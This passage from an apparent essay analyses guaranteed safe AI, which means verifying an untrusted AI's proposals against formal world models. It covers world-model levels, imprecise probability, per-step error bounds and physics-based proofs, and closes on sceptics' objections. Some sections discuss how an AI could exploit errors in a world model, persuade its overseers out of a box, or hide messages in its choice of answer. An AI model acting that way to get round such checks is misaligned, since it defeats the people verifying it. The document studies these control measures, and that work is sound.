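Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network. Ammann compares it to older proposals for "boxing" an AI, which would have allowed it only to answer questions. Those proposals were weaker than they looked, because an AI can do harm by persuading the person who asks. In guaranteed safe AI, the system can propose anything, and a check on its proposals serves as the box.

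Dalrymple wants guarantees of the form "if A is true of the system now, the probability that B is true at a certain later time lies within this range". These resemble Hoare triples, with a time and a probability added to the precondition and postcondition. A specification might limit the chance that a controller injures somebody who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. An untrusted AI can search for the proof, because a simple, formally verified checker tests whether the proof is valid.

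The specification is hard to write even for a car. Goldhaber's example was a double yellow line, which a car should almost never cross but should cross to avoid a person in the road. Somebody also has to decide what chance of harm is acceptable. Ammann sees an advantage in having to write such choices down, because others could then argue about them.

### Six levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of making a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column applies each level to a controller that heats a room.

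| Level | World model | For the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so any assumptions are implicit in the AI's training data and design | A controller that has learned from old thermostat records |
| 1 | A black-box simulator that has learned from data | A neural network that predicts the next temperature |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal, probabilistic models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models scientists have written | A program that proposes heating equations and ranks the textbook one highly |
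| 3 | Causal, probabilistic models that human experts have audited in full | Equations that a heating engineer has read and approved |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | The same equations, with a proof that physics allows nothing outside them |
| 5 | No particular model, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No statement about rooms at all |

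Level 0 falls outside the framework, since the verifier would have nothing to check outputs against. A level 1 simulator could at least predict whether harm would occur. But Joar Skalse, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote in an online discussion of the paper that people could not interpret such a model, and so might not trust it very much without some theoretical guarantee about how it had learned. Dalrymple is aiming for levels 2 to 4. He wants teams of people to audit the models, since every later conclusion depends on them.

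Level 4 depends on whether proofs can rest on fundamental physics, which is itself disputed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes sound abstractions of physical laws among the approaches worth pursuing, but adds that they "remain challenging to construct". Level 5 is the strongest level but covers the least. A theorem about only the AI's inputs and outputs might hold in every world, for example that a tiny change to a picture never changes the label the AI gives it. Dalrymple notes that no kind of physical safety can be expressed as such a theorem.

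### Sound without being exact

Suppose a heater warms a room by between 1 and 3 degrees a minute, and the rate may change unpredictably from one minute to the next. The room never gets warmer while the heater is off. A controller checks the temperature every minute, switches the heater off if the room is at 46 degrees or above, and otherwise switches it on. The room starts below 49 degrees, and the specification is that it never passes 49.

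1. If the temperature is below 46 at a check, the heater runs for a minute and adds at most 3 degrees. The room stays below 49 throughout.
2. If the temperature is 46 or above, the heater is off and the room gets no warmer. If it was below 49, it stays below 49.
3. So a room that is below 49 at one check is still below 49 at the next, and this continues for as long as the controller runs.

The proof holds whether the true rate is 1.2 or 2.9. The model is too imprecise to be useful as a forecast. If the heater ran for ten minutes from 20 degrees, the model would allow any result from 30 to 50. But the proof depends only on the upper end of that range.

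An engineer who cared more about accuracy might measure the average rate, 2 degrees, and use that in the model. This model would usually predict the temperature better, but it would also let the engineer prove that a room starting below 48 never passes 48. That guarantee would be false, because on a day when the rate is 2.5, such a room could go from 45.9 to 48.4.

The cautious model fails too if the true rate is outside its range. At 5 degrees a minute, a room at 45.9 would reach 50.9. A room that started at 20 degrees would go through 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 to 50, which is over the limit. But a tester who always started at 21 would see nothing wrong, because the room would reach exactly 46 and the controller would switch off in time.

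This partly answers Littlewood and Strigini's complaint that nobody knows how to give a program a margin of strength like a bridge's. Here the margin is in the model. An engineer who has never measured a rise of more than 2.6 degrees can prove the theorem for a rise of 3. Like the extra steel in a bridge, this margin covers errors in a quantity the engineer thought of, but it would not cover a second heater that was missing from the model.

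Proponents also point out that a model can leave out most of the detail. They cite a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. The robot played well, but the proponents acknowledge that nobody proved a limit on the simulation's error. A robot that misjudges one ball in fifty is still a good player, so its success is weak evidence that anyone can build models that are never wrong in the dangerous direction.

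### People and other things nobody can predict

Now suppose a tenant has a portable heater, and the room becomes dangerous only if the heater stays on for three minutes in a row. A modeller might estimate that it is on one minute in a hundred, treat the minutes as independent, and put the chance of danger at one in a million. But someone who is cold is usually still cold two minutes later, so the right answer is probably closer to one in a hundred.

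A nondeterministic model avoids the mistake by assigning no probability. It allows the portable heater to be on or off in any minute, and the proof has to cover a tenant who never turns it off. Dalrymple calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty without them. The approach is particularly suited to modeling people, because they react to the system, so a frequency that engineers measured beforehand may no longer be right. A proof that covers every choice holds even if somebody is trying to make the system fail, as long as the model includes what that person does.

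The drawback of a nondeterministic model is that it leaves out things people know. An electricity company cannot predict when one household will boil a kettle, but it knows fairly well how a million households behave together. If its model allowed each household to do anything at any time, the company would have to plan for a million kettles boiling at once. Dalrymple therefore wants one mathematical language that can express both probabilities and nondeterministic choices.

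Imprecise probability is one way to combine them. The modeller gives a range instead of a single probability, and the proof has to cover every value in that range. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) uses the example of a robot moving along a line of points, whose chance of succeeding at each move lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The extreme cases after two attempts are as follows.

| Chance of success at each move | Robot has not moved | Robot has moved once | Robot has moved twice |
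|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 both times | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 once and 0.9 once | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 both times | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

These three distributions and all their mixtures form a credal set. Suppose it is dangerous for the robot not to move. If the specification allows a 20 per cent chance of this, the verifier accepts, because the worst case is 16 per cent. If it allows 10 per cent, the verifier rejects, although the real chance would be only 4 per cent if the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time. A range is a weaker assumption than a single number, but it still requires a reason to believe that the chance of success never falls below 0.6.

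### Other replies to the objection

Critics say that nobody can write a good enough model of most places where people would want to use AI. Proponents answer that every approach to safety assumes something about the world, and that they write their assumptions down. A company that tests a chatbot and then releases it is assuming that the public's requests will resemble the test prompts. If the company had to write that assumption into a world model, other people could challenge it.

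That is Jackson's case for writing down domain assumptions. It is a good one, but it has the same weakness, since nobody can point to an assumption that was left out. A world model is also likely to be far longer than a list of facts about a lift. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that nobody would read a 20,000-line proof, but that no longer matters because software can check the proof. A proof checker can't tell us whether a 20,000-line world model is true, so people have to read it. Proponents expect AI to draft most of the larger models, since writing them by hand would take too long, and experts to audit the drafts. If the experts only skim them, the assumptions will be written down but mostly unexamined.

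A cleverer reply starts from the fear that AI could reliably carry out long, harmful plans. Such an AI would have to predict the consequences of its actions well. So if it is possible, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible too, and people might use AI to build them.

This argument works against anybody who believes both that the world is too complicated to model and that AI will soon manipulate it expertly, but it proves less than its proponents need. A planner needs only one course of action that works, and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a verifier needs limits on everything that might happen. An AI also doesn't need to manipulate the world reliably to be dangerous. If its plans failed 99 times out of 100, it could still do terrible harm with the one that succeeded, and a person who releases a pathogen doesn't need to predict where it will spread.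 Finally, an accurate model might exist only as billions of numbers inside a neural network, where neither an auditor nor a verifier could use it.

In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic argued that a usable world model would have to be about as capable as the AI it was checking. Skalse replied that it only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, for the outputs the AI may produce, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. The critic answered that a safety variable can depend on almost anything, and that engineers can already check bridges without a new kind of world model. Skalse's best example of a new kind was a model of the human body detailed enough to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, which AI tools might soon make possible.

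Both have a point, because how much of the world the model must include depends on the specification. A modest model of the hardware might be enough to prove that an AI never sends messages outside one channel. To prove that the messages it does send never lead to harm, the model would have to include the people who read them.

### A bound on each step

Proponents can also concede that the model will sometimes be wrong, and calculate what follows. The model is wrong at a step if the world does something that the model does not allow. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of this at the next step is at most ε, and that the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps.

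1. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. If it has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. So it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
3. If it is right at every step, everything that happens is something the proof covers, so nothing unsafe happens.
4. So the policy is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

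The true probability may be higher, since an error in the model need not lead to harm. At one step a minute, the heater takes a little under 17 hours to complete 1,000 steps.

| ε | Safe for 1,000 steps, at least | Safe for a year of one-minute steps, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36.8 per cent | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9 per cent | 59 per cent |

Proponents suggest verifying an AI for a limited period and requiring it to pass again before it continues. This makes the proofs easier, but by itself it doesn't improve the last column. If the same model is used every day, multiplying the 365 daily guarantees gives the same 59 per cent. The pauses help if people use them to correct the model.

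The formula does not give the value of ε. By the statisticians' rule, 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most one in a million requires about three million steps without an error. If each step lasts a minute, a heater company could collect these by watching a thousand rooms for about two days, but the operator of a single national electricity grid would need nearly six years.

Even then, the tester's figure describes the rooms as they were during the test. The second step of the argument requires ε to hold whatever has happened so far, including whatever the AI has done. Suppose the thousand rooms had old thermostats that switched off at 40 degrees. The test would contain no information about how fast the heaters warm a room from 40 to 46, where the new controller may spend most of its time. Training might also steer the AI toward the exceptions without anybody intending it. If its designers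 reward it for warming rooms quickly, it will learn to run the heater when conditions make the temperature rise unusually fast, which is also when the rise is most likely to exceed 3 degrees.

Researchers have found the same problem in learned world models. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes how errors can build up over a long imagined sequence of events and how optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. *When World Models Lie* (2026) considers filters that use a learned model to judge whether a situation is safe. Prediction errors can make such a filter too strict, or overconfident in unsafe situations. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines model exploitation and concludes that it is inevitable if the AI can choose from a rich enough set of policies.

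These papers mostly concern models that predict what will happen, whereas a cautious model sets bounds on what could happen. If the bounds include everything that can happen, there are no errors to exploit. But a model that is right except with probability ε does have errors, and the ε that matters is the probability of error in the situations the AI brings about. The formal result does not show how large this ε would be, because its definition classifies a model only as exploitable or not.

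People can limit the effect by giving the AI fewer outputs to choose from. Suppose that N different outputs would pass the check, and that each has at most a one in a million chance of running into an error in the model. Even an AI that knew where all the errors were could not raise the chance above N in a million. With ten acceptable outputs, that bound is one in 100,000, but with a million it is worthless. Proponents have suggested that a verifier could demand a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one, so that the AI cannot hide a message in its choice of answer. This would also leave the AI very little room to steer toward errors in the model, since it could only give the answer or withhold it. However, most useful tasks have many acceptable answers.

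### The cost of caution

An engineer can always make ε smaller by making the model looser, since a model that allows more is less likely to exclude what really happens. The verifier then has more possibilities to guard against. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves a general version of this for a guard that must accept or refuse an action without observing the whole state of the world. The most permissive sound guard accepts an action only if it is acceptable in every world that fits the guard's observations. Adding possible worlds can therefore only reduce what the guard accepts.

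The heater's controller has to switch off at 49 degrees minus the largest possible rise in a minute. If the temperature can rise by up to 10 degrees, the controller must switch off at 39. If it can rise by up to 30, the controller must switch off at 19, so it won't heat a room that is at 20. If the model sets no limit on the rise, the controller can never switch the heater on, so it meets the specification but leaves the tenant without heat.

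A thermometer that may be wrong by a degree either way has a similar effect to the valve's pressure sensor. With a rise of at most 3 degrees, the controller must now switch the heating off at a reading of 45 instead of 46, even though the room may be at 44, where another minute of heating would be safe.

For some tasks there may be no useful level of caution. The critic who argued with Skalse imagined a gate that decides which programs a computer may run. If the gate's world model cannot distinguish safe code from code with zero-days (flaws the defenders don't yet know about), a cautious gate will let no code run. According to the critic, making the gate more or less conservative would not help. The model would have to recognise the flaws, and that probably requires nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

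Proponents give a more promising example from biology. Scientists would need an impossible amount of detail to predict exactly how ill a virus would make somebody. But the proponents argue that it would be enough, to guarantee that the virus cannot infect people, to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets it in. They admit that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The guarantee would be sound only if the list of surface proteins were complete and the virus had no other way in.

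How many good options a cautious model rules out therefore depends on how much people already know about the subject. Dalrymple looks for applications that scientists understand in principle, where small differences in starting conditions don't ruin the forecast and the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. One of his examples is balancing an electricity grid. If grid operators gave up the plans that a cautious model couldn't show to be safe, they would probably still have good ones left. Proponents don't expect to guarantee the safety of a chatbot, because nobody knows how to specify formally what is safe to say. A gate that had to account for every effect a sentence might have on its reader would reject every sentence.

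## The view that proofs can rest on fundamental physics

A cautious model of a heated room might assume that the temperature never rises by more than 3 degrees in a minute, and engineers usually justify such a limit by measuring heaters. Some proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope for a better justification, a proof that the laws of physics allow nothing faster. A model justified this way would be a level 4 world model, the most ambitious kind that still describes the physical world. It would also weaken Fetzer's objection, because although the laws of physics rest on experience too, physicists have tested them far more thoroughly than any manufacturer has tested a heater.

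### Hardware as reliable as a law of nature

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can control an AI much cleverer than they are by relying on limits that cleverness cannot overcome. No AI can prove a false theorem, build a perpetual motion machine or travel faster than light. They want engineers to add to these limits by building "provably compliant hardware", such as a lock that opens only for the correct key, an aircraft that will not fly into a building, or a graphics processor that runs only programs carrying a proof of safety. They write that running a forbidden program on such a processor would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

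The comparison overstates the processor's guarantee. Conservation of energy limits every machine, however it is built, whereas the processor's guarantee holds only if its parts are where the drawings show them. A proof about a particular lock or chip therefore needs a description of that object as well as the laws of physics, and that description is a domain assumption like any other. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that much of the work remains, and their list of open problems includes bounding the error from treating a physical device as a computation.

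They also argue that safety requires a proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that obeys them. They reason that if a system has no proof of safety, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a capable AI may find it. This is right for a program on an idealised computer, where the axioms fully determine what happens, but not for a physical object. The theorem only guarantees that some unsafe structure obeys the axioms, and that structure need not be the real one. For example, if the axioms about a steel lock omit the fact that steel is hard, they are also true of a lock soft enough to break by hand. Nobody could then prove the steel lock secure, but it would be no easier to break.

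### Why the laws of everyday matter may be complete

Proofs that rest on fundamental physics need laws that people can rely on, but physics is unfinished. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

The best answer comes from the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life. He means Einstein's theory of gravity and the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every other force.

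1. These laws form an effective field theory, which aims to be accurate only up to a certain energy. Whatever happens at higher energies can affect lower ones only by changing the strengths of known forces, which physicists measure anyway, or through effects that shrink as the energy falls.
2. Experiments have tested the theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Carroll puts everyday processes below 10⁹, and breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10.
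3. So anything missing from our account of everyday matter would have to be a particle or force that acts at low energies, strongly enough to make a difference.
4. Suppose it is a particle that bounces off electrons. By a principle called crossing symmetry, an electron and its antiparticle could then annihilate and produce the new particle, at a rate tied to how strongly it bounces. Particle colliders would have produced it. The decays of one known particle, the Z boson, also leave room for only three kinds of light neutrino.
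5. Suppose instead it is a force that acts over visible distances. Physicists have searched for such forces with delicately suspended weights, and have ruled out any as strong as gravity at distances of more than about a tenth of a millimetre.

Anything still undiscovered must therefore be too heavy, too weak or too short-lived to matter here. Dark matter, for instance, makes up most of the matter in the universe but passes through a heater with no noticeable effect.

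This is a good reply to Goertzel. Bridges designed with Newton's mechanics stayed up after physicists replaced it, because the new theory agreed with the old one wherever people had tested it well. Carroll does not call his argument a proof, and it depends on quantum field theory being the right framework. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions a related assumption, that the behaviour of large things always depends on that of small ones. This assumption comes from experience with things like cloth and thread, and it may not hold at scales far smaller than an atom. That doubt matters less to an engineer, who would be happy to start from atoms.

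*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adopts Carroll's conclusion and sensibly adds that the specification should require the system never to leave the conditions in which the laws are known to be accurate.

### What a sound abstraction of physics is

A heating controller can't track every molecule, so an engineer has to replace the molecules with a simpler quantity, such as temperature, without losing the guarantee. In a footnote, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a four-part condition for doing this.

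- X is the set of real states. For the room, a state is the position and velocity of every molecule.
- f is the real dynamics, which takes the state now to the state a minute later.
- a is the abstraction relation, which links each real state to the simpler descriptions that fit it. Here it gives the temperature, rounded down to a whole degree.
- g is the abstract dynamics, which acts only on the simpler descriptions. With the heater on, it takes 20 to "21, 22 or 23".

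The condition is

f # a ⪯ a # g

where # means "and then". On the left, the room runs for a minute and then somebody describes the result, perhaps as 22. On the right, somebody describes the room first, as 20, and then applies g to get 21, 22 or 23. The sign ⪯ requires everything on the left to be among the possibilities on the right. This has to be true for every arrangement of molecules that counts as 20 degrees, and likewise for every other temperature. If it is, the same reasoning applies to the next minute and the one after, so anything an engineer proves about all the behaviours of g is true of the molecules as well.

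Abstractions of this kind can be stacked. Suppose b is a further simplification, from temperatures to "safe" and "too hot", with its own dynamics h, and that g # b ⪯ b # h. Then

f # a # b ⪯ a # g # b ⪯ a # b # h

so h is a sound description of the molecules, and whoever uses h never has to think about them. Proponents have this in mind when they suggest treating fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and atoms as made of elementary particles.

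The room example shows that the condition is harder to meet than it looks. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. If a warm room has cooled by losing heat to its walls, reversing the velocity of every molecule in the air and the walls would send the heat back and warm the air with the heater off. Newton's laws allow that reversed arrangement in a cool room, so a model in which rooms never warm up by themselves is not sound for every arrangement of molecules. Such arrangements are so improbable that nobody will ever encounter one, but that is a claim about how molecules start out, which the laws of motion don't contain. The footnote's f and g involve probabilities, and a usable version for rooms would have to specify how likely the starting arrangements are.

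### From particles to a valve

A complete chain for the valve of the first section would need at least four steps.

| From | To | What people have now |
|---|---|---|
| Quarks and the gluons that bind them | Atomic nuclei | Supercomputer calculations for the simplest cases |
| Nuclei and electrons | Atoms and molecules | An exact solution for hydrogen, approximations for nearly everything else |
| Molecules | Gases, liquids and solids | Theorems about idealised gases, with simulation and measurement for the rest |
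| Materials | Valves, heaters and chips | Engineering formulas with measured constants |

The most impressive recent theorem concerns the third step. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a rigorous derivation of the laws of fluids from the motion of atoms. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) gives one. It starts with a large number of hard spheres that obey Newton's laws, collide without losing energy and begin in a random arrangement. As the spheres become more numerous and smaller, while the gas stays thin, their behaviour approaches the Boltzmann equation, which describes how many particles are in each place with each velocity. As collisions become more frequent, the Boltzmann equation leads to the standard equations of fluid flow.

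A theorem about a limit does not by itself bound the error for a particular room. Deng and colleagues do give an error bound for the step to Boltzmann's equation, but it holds only under a strict condition. The product of three quantities, each counted as at least 1, must be much smaller than √(log |log ε|), where ε is the diameter of a sphere in a box one unit wide. The three quantities are the collision rate, a measure of how extreme the gas is, and the length of time. For spheres the size of air molecules in a box a metre wide, the square root is about 1.75, while the collision rate alone, in the theorem's units, is about 3 million. Smaller spheres would barely help, because increasing the square root to 4 would require an ε with nearly four million zeros after the decimal point. Deng and colleagues aimed to answer Hilbert's question about the limit, rather than to provide guarantees for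 devices such as heaters. A guarantee for real air would need a much stronger theorem, and one about molecules that attract each other.

The equations at the top of this step also have limits. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, report that OpenAI has released a proof, with a version in the proof assistant Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in a finite time if a suitable force acts on the fluid. In such a solution the fluid's speed grows without limit, but no real molecule can travel faster than light, so the equations must stop describing the fluid before the blow-up. A sound abstraction would have to include the conditions under which the equations apply, and the verifier would have to prove that the system stays within them.

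### Whether water has to freeze

Physicists have long known that the laws are hard to apply directly. *Reduction to the Fundamental*, a lecture on the philosophy of physics, quotes Paul Dirac's 1929 remark that the laws behind all of chemistry were known, but that applying them exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". Computers have helped less than one might expect, because describing n two-state particles in quantum mechanics generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that level 4 models would require an immense amount of computation.

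The AI safety writers Steven Byrnes and Oliver Habryka argued online in 2024 about how much this matters. Omohundro had cited Carroll to show that safety proofs have a complete physics to build on. Habryka offered to bet that some everyday experience would turn out to depend on physics nobody yet understands. He pointed out that people cannot calculate what the Standard Model predicts about turbulence or most materials, so they would not notice if its predictions there were wrong. His main example was water. Somebody who knew quantum field theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze would not know how it freezes under pressure or that a form called ice VII exists, because physicists find the right approximations by looking at real ice.

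Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, replied that some forces can be ignored. Gravity between molecules is far too weak to affect freezing, and the weak nuclear force mainly causes certain kinds of radioactivity. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light. The theory of these is extremely accurate, and two very different ways of measuring its main constant agree to about one part in 100 million. It is hard to imagine a new effect that changes how trillions of molecules behave together but never shows up in measurements of single atoms. Byrnes therefore thought that a hypothetical computer with unlimited computing power, given only the Standard Model, would calculate the correct freezing point.

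Byrnes also answered the suspicion that simulations give the right results because people adjust them until they do. For decades, the standard method for calculating semiconductor properties gave band gaps (the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current) that were too small, and researchers kept publishing these results even though everyone in the field knew the right values. He took this as a sign that most researchers were not cheating.

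Each conceded some points. Habryka accepted that physicists can rule out particular influences, such as gravity between water molecules, and that the basic theory helps people look for good approximations. Byrnes granted that some individual papers probably do tune their approximations to fit, and was not sure whether anyone had calculated water's freezing point from first principles. He also said he probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification.

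Byrnes is probably right that freezing follows from the known laws, because the alternative requires an effect that no precise experiment has detected so far. But a verifier needs a derivation that somebody can carry out, with a proved bound on the error at each step. Physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out and have good reasons to think it small. That is enough for science but well short of a proof. Most engineers take the strength of a steel from tests on samples rather than from fundamental laws, and they would trust the tests over a calculation from quarks if the two disagreed.

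### Starting points and chaos

Even with perfect physical laws and an unlimited computer, we would need to know the current state of the world to predict what happens next, because the laws don't contain it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes this with the example of whether a molecule is poisonous. The answer depends on what human cells contain, which is a result of evolution. Scientists have to infer it from observation because they can't deduce it from physics.

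Observations have errors, and in a chaotic system small errors grow quickly. For example, a pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from its end obeys simple laws but moves in wild loops. Suppose any error in its position doubles every second, and somebody measures its starting position to within a millionth of a metre.

- After 10 seconds the error is about a millimetre.
- After 20 seconds it is about a metre, and the forecast is useless.
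- If the measurement were a thousand times better, the forecast would last only 10 seconds longer.
- For a forecast of 100 seconds, the first measurement would have to be accurate to about 10⁻³⁰ metres. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across.

In general, the forecast lasts for the error's doubling time multiplied by log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error), so even huge improvements in measurement extend it very little.

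Omohundro replied in the same discussion that predicting a system's path is only one way to prove things about it. An argument from energy can work better. Suppose both rods of the double pendulum are a metre long, with equal weights at the joint and the end, and the pendulum is released from rest with both rods horizontal. Let y₁ and y₂ be the heights of the upper and lower weights above the pivot.

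1. At the start both heights are 0 and nothing is moving. Energy cannot increase, so y₁ + y₂ can never be more than 0.
2. The lower rod is a metre long, so y₂ is at most y₁ + 1.
3. Adding the two inequalities gives 2y₂ ≤ 1, so the lower weight never rises more than half a metre above the pivot.

This is true after a second or a century, with or without friction, and it requires no forecast of the pendulum's motion. A verifier can therefore determine whether the pendulum can hit a lamp one metre above the pivot, but not whether it will hit something within its reach at a given moment. Chaos rules out many statements about what will happen, but some useful statements about what cannot happen can still be made.

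### Laws that hold where people have arranged things

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has a more radical objection, that there may be no good reason to believe the laws apply outside the conditions in which physicists can model them. *Reduction to the Fundamental* summarises her argument from *Fundamentalism vs. the Patchwork of Laws* (Cartwright 1994). In her example, somebody drops a banknote in a windy square. Under Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and physicists will insist that the banknote obeys the law once they include the force of the wind. Cartwright asks how they know, since nobody has a model that gives the force of the wind on a fluttering piece of paper. They can infer the force from the note's motion, but only by assuming the law. She concludes that we have good reason to believe the laws where physicists' models fit, mostly in situations that people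 chose or built for the purpose, and that elsewhere the world may follow a patchwork of more local laws.

Hoefer gives a good reply to Cartwright in *For Fundamentalism*. The same few kinds of particle make up nearly everything, and a hydrogen atom in a laboratory is much like one in a living room. When physicists solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics for hydrogen, the solution gives the colours of light that hydrogen emits, with no adjustment. The simplest explanation is that the equation, or something very close to it, holds everywhere. Hoefer objects that Cartwright will let people believe a law holds in a given place only after they have demonstrated it there, which amounts to refusing to generalise.

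Hoefer's claim about nature seems the more likely one. But a proof that rests on physics needs the demonstration that he says it is unreasonable to demand. To prove something about the gas in an engine's cylinder, a verifier needs a model of that gas, and it doesn't help to know that a true model exists. Hoefer partly accepts this, since he ends by recommending Cartwright's philosophy to engineers.

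Cartwright's answer to him contains a good working rule. She thinks a theory holds wherever its concepts can correctly describe all the relevant features of the situation, inside a laboratory or out. Engineers can arrange for this, much like putting the banknote in a vacuum tube, by shielding a circuit from stray fields, keeping a chip within its temperature range or enclosing a mechanism so that nothing can fall into it. Omohundro similarly says that people should design systems whose safety can be proved, and need not prove anything about existing systems.

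### Physics in proof assistants

Work on these proofs has begun. Krippendorf and colleagues describe Physlib, a shared Lean library of physics with definitions and theorems from electromagnetism, quantum theory and other fields. Formalising physics has already exposed mistakes. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for the stability of a theory with extra Higgs particles, and an attempt to prove it in Lean showed that the condition failed in some borderline cases.

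The coverage of formalised physics is still thin for this purpose. *AxQM* (2026), a set of test problems for AI provers, is limited to quantum systems that a finite list of numbers can describe. That includes the spin of an electron but not an electron moving around a proton, so even Hoefer's hydrogen atom is out of reach. Other groups have formalised parts of control theory, chemical physics and power grid analysis, and there is older work on verifying optical systems. These proofs generally start from the equations that scientists and engineers already use. Krippendorf and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that a proof can start from any model it states as a condition, and that somebody may later derive the model from something deeper. This is sound advice, and it means that for now a Lean proof about a power grid is only as reliable as the grid equations.

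A checked proof may also be about the wrong thing. In quantum mechanics, the order in which one multiplies a particle's position q and momentum p matters. In suitable units, qp − pq = i, where i is the square root of −1. *FormalScience* (2026) describes an AI-assisted translation into Lean of a formula that depends on this. The formula multiplies out to ½(q² + p² + i(qp − pq)), which should equal ½(q² + p² − 1). The Lean version declared q and p to be ordinary complex numbers, for which qp − pq is 0, so the −1 disappears. Lean accepted the proof, which was correct, but the theorem no longer described a quantum particle.

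Physicists can catch such errors by proving that a definition has the expected properties, much as cryptographers check that decryption undoes encryption. Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish whether a formal statement expresses the intended physics from whether that physics fits the system under study. Lean cannot settle either question. *Lean4Physics* (2025) attributes the difficulty to physics itself, which rests on rules inferred from experiments and lacks definitions as explicit as those of mathematics.

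### What physical bounds can do

The useful results so far come from a few general laws that can be applied with little information about the system. For example, conservation of energy can supply the figure of 3 degrees a minute needed for the heating controller if the heater draws at most 2 kilowatts and the room is sealed and contains 50 cubic metres of air.

1. In a minute the heater gives off at most 2,000 × 60 = 120,000 joules.
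2. The air weighs about 60 kilograms, and warming it by a degree takes about 43,000 joules.
3. So the average temperature rises by at most 120,000 ÷ 43,000, or about 2.8 degrees, even if the walls and furniture absorb nothing.

The argument doesn't require a model of the air currents. It does assume that the heater draws no more than 2 kilowatts, which a fuse can enforce, and that nothing else heats the room. The tenant's portable heater would still violate the second assumption. But both assumptions are simple and an electrician can check them, which is an improvement on relying on a curve fitted to last winter's temperatures.

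The speed of light can similarly be used to check how far away a computer is. Light takes a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres. If an inspector sends a computer an unpredictable question and the correct answer comes back within 2 milliseconds, whatever answered was no more than 300 kilometres away, however intelligent it is. But the answer does not show which machine sent it, since the computer's owner could have given the secret needed for the answer to another machine within that distance.

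Physics can support more detailed claims about simple devices designed to be easy to analyse, such as a fuse, a mechanical stop, or a circuit that forces every voltage to one of two values. Few steps of reasoning connect the properties of the materials to the behaviour of such a device, and manufacturers can test the least certain steps on thousands of copies. Protecting these devices from tampering is a separate problem, which Tegmark and Omohundro list as unsolved.

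The method does not extend to organisms and societies. Carroll's argument does not cover psychology or economics, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to treat human behaviour as nondeterministic instead of deriving it. Limits on energy, speed and heat can limit the harm a machine does by heating, hitting or crushing. But a virus weighs far less than a speck of dust, and whether it makes somebody ill depends on the shapes of a few proteins. Speaking a sentence takes almost no energy, so no physical limit separates a harmless remark from one that starts a run on a bank.

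## The view that the models will fail where AI is most dangerous

Physical bounds are least useful for organisms and people, where current sceptics of guaranteed safe AI think most of the danger from AI lies. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody should expect verification to give strong guarantees against the major threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library that about a million programmers use, made a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Neither is hostile to formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds says he quite likes it, but he turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

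People who hold this view object to the size of the promises. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that their approach was the only one that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, and that it would soon be technically feasible. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark included a designer pandemic among the harms that engineers could prevent by using the laws of physics.

### Dickson's limits

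Dickson begins by noting that drones do not come with a proof that they will never hurt anyone, and DNA synthesisers, machines that build strands of DNA to order, do not come with a proof that they cannot make smallpox. Manufacturers would profit from such proofs even if AI did not exist, so he takes their absence as a sign that they are impractical. This is fair evidence about the past but weaker evidence about the next few years, because until recently proofs took so much labour that few companies would have paid for one.

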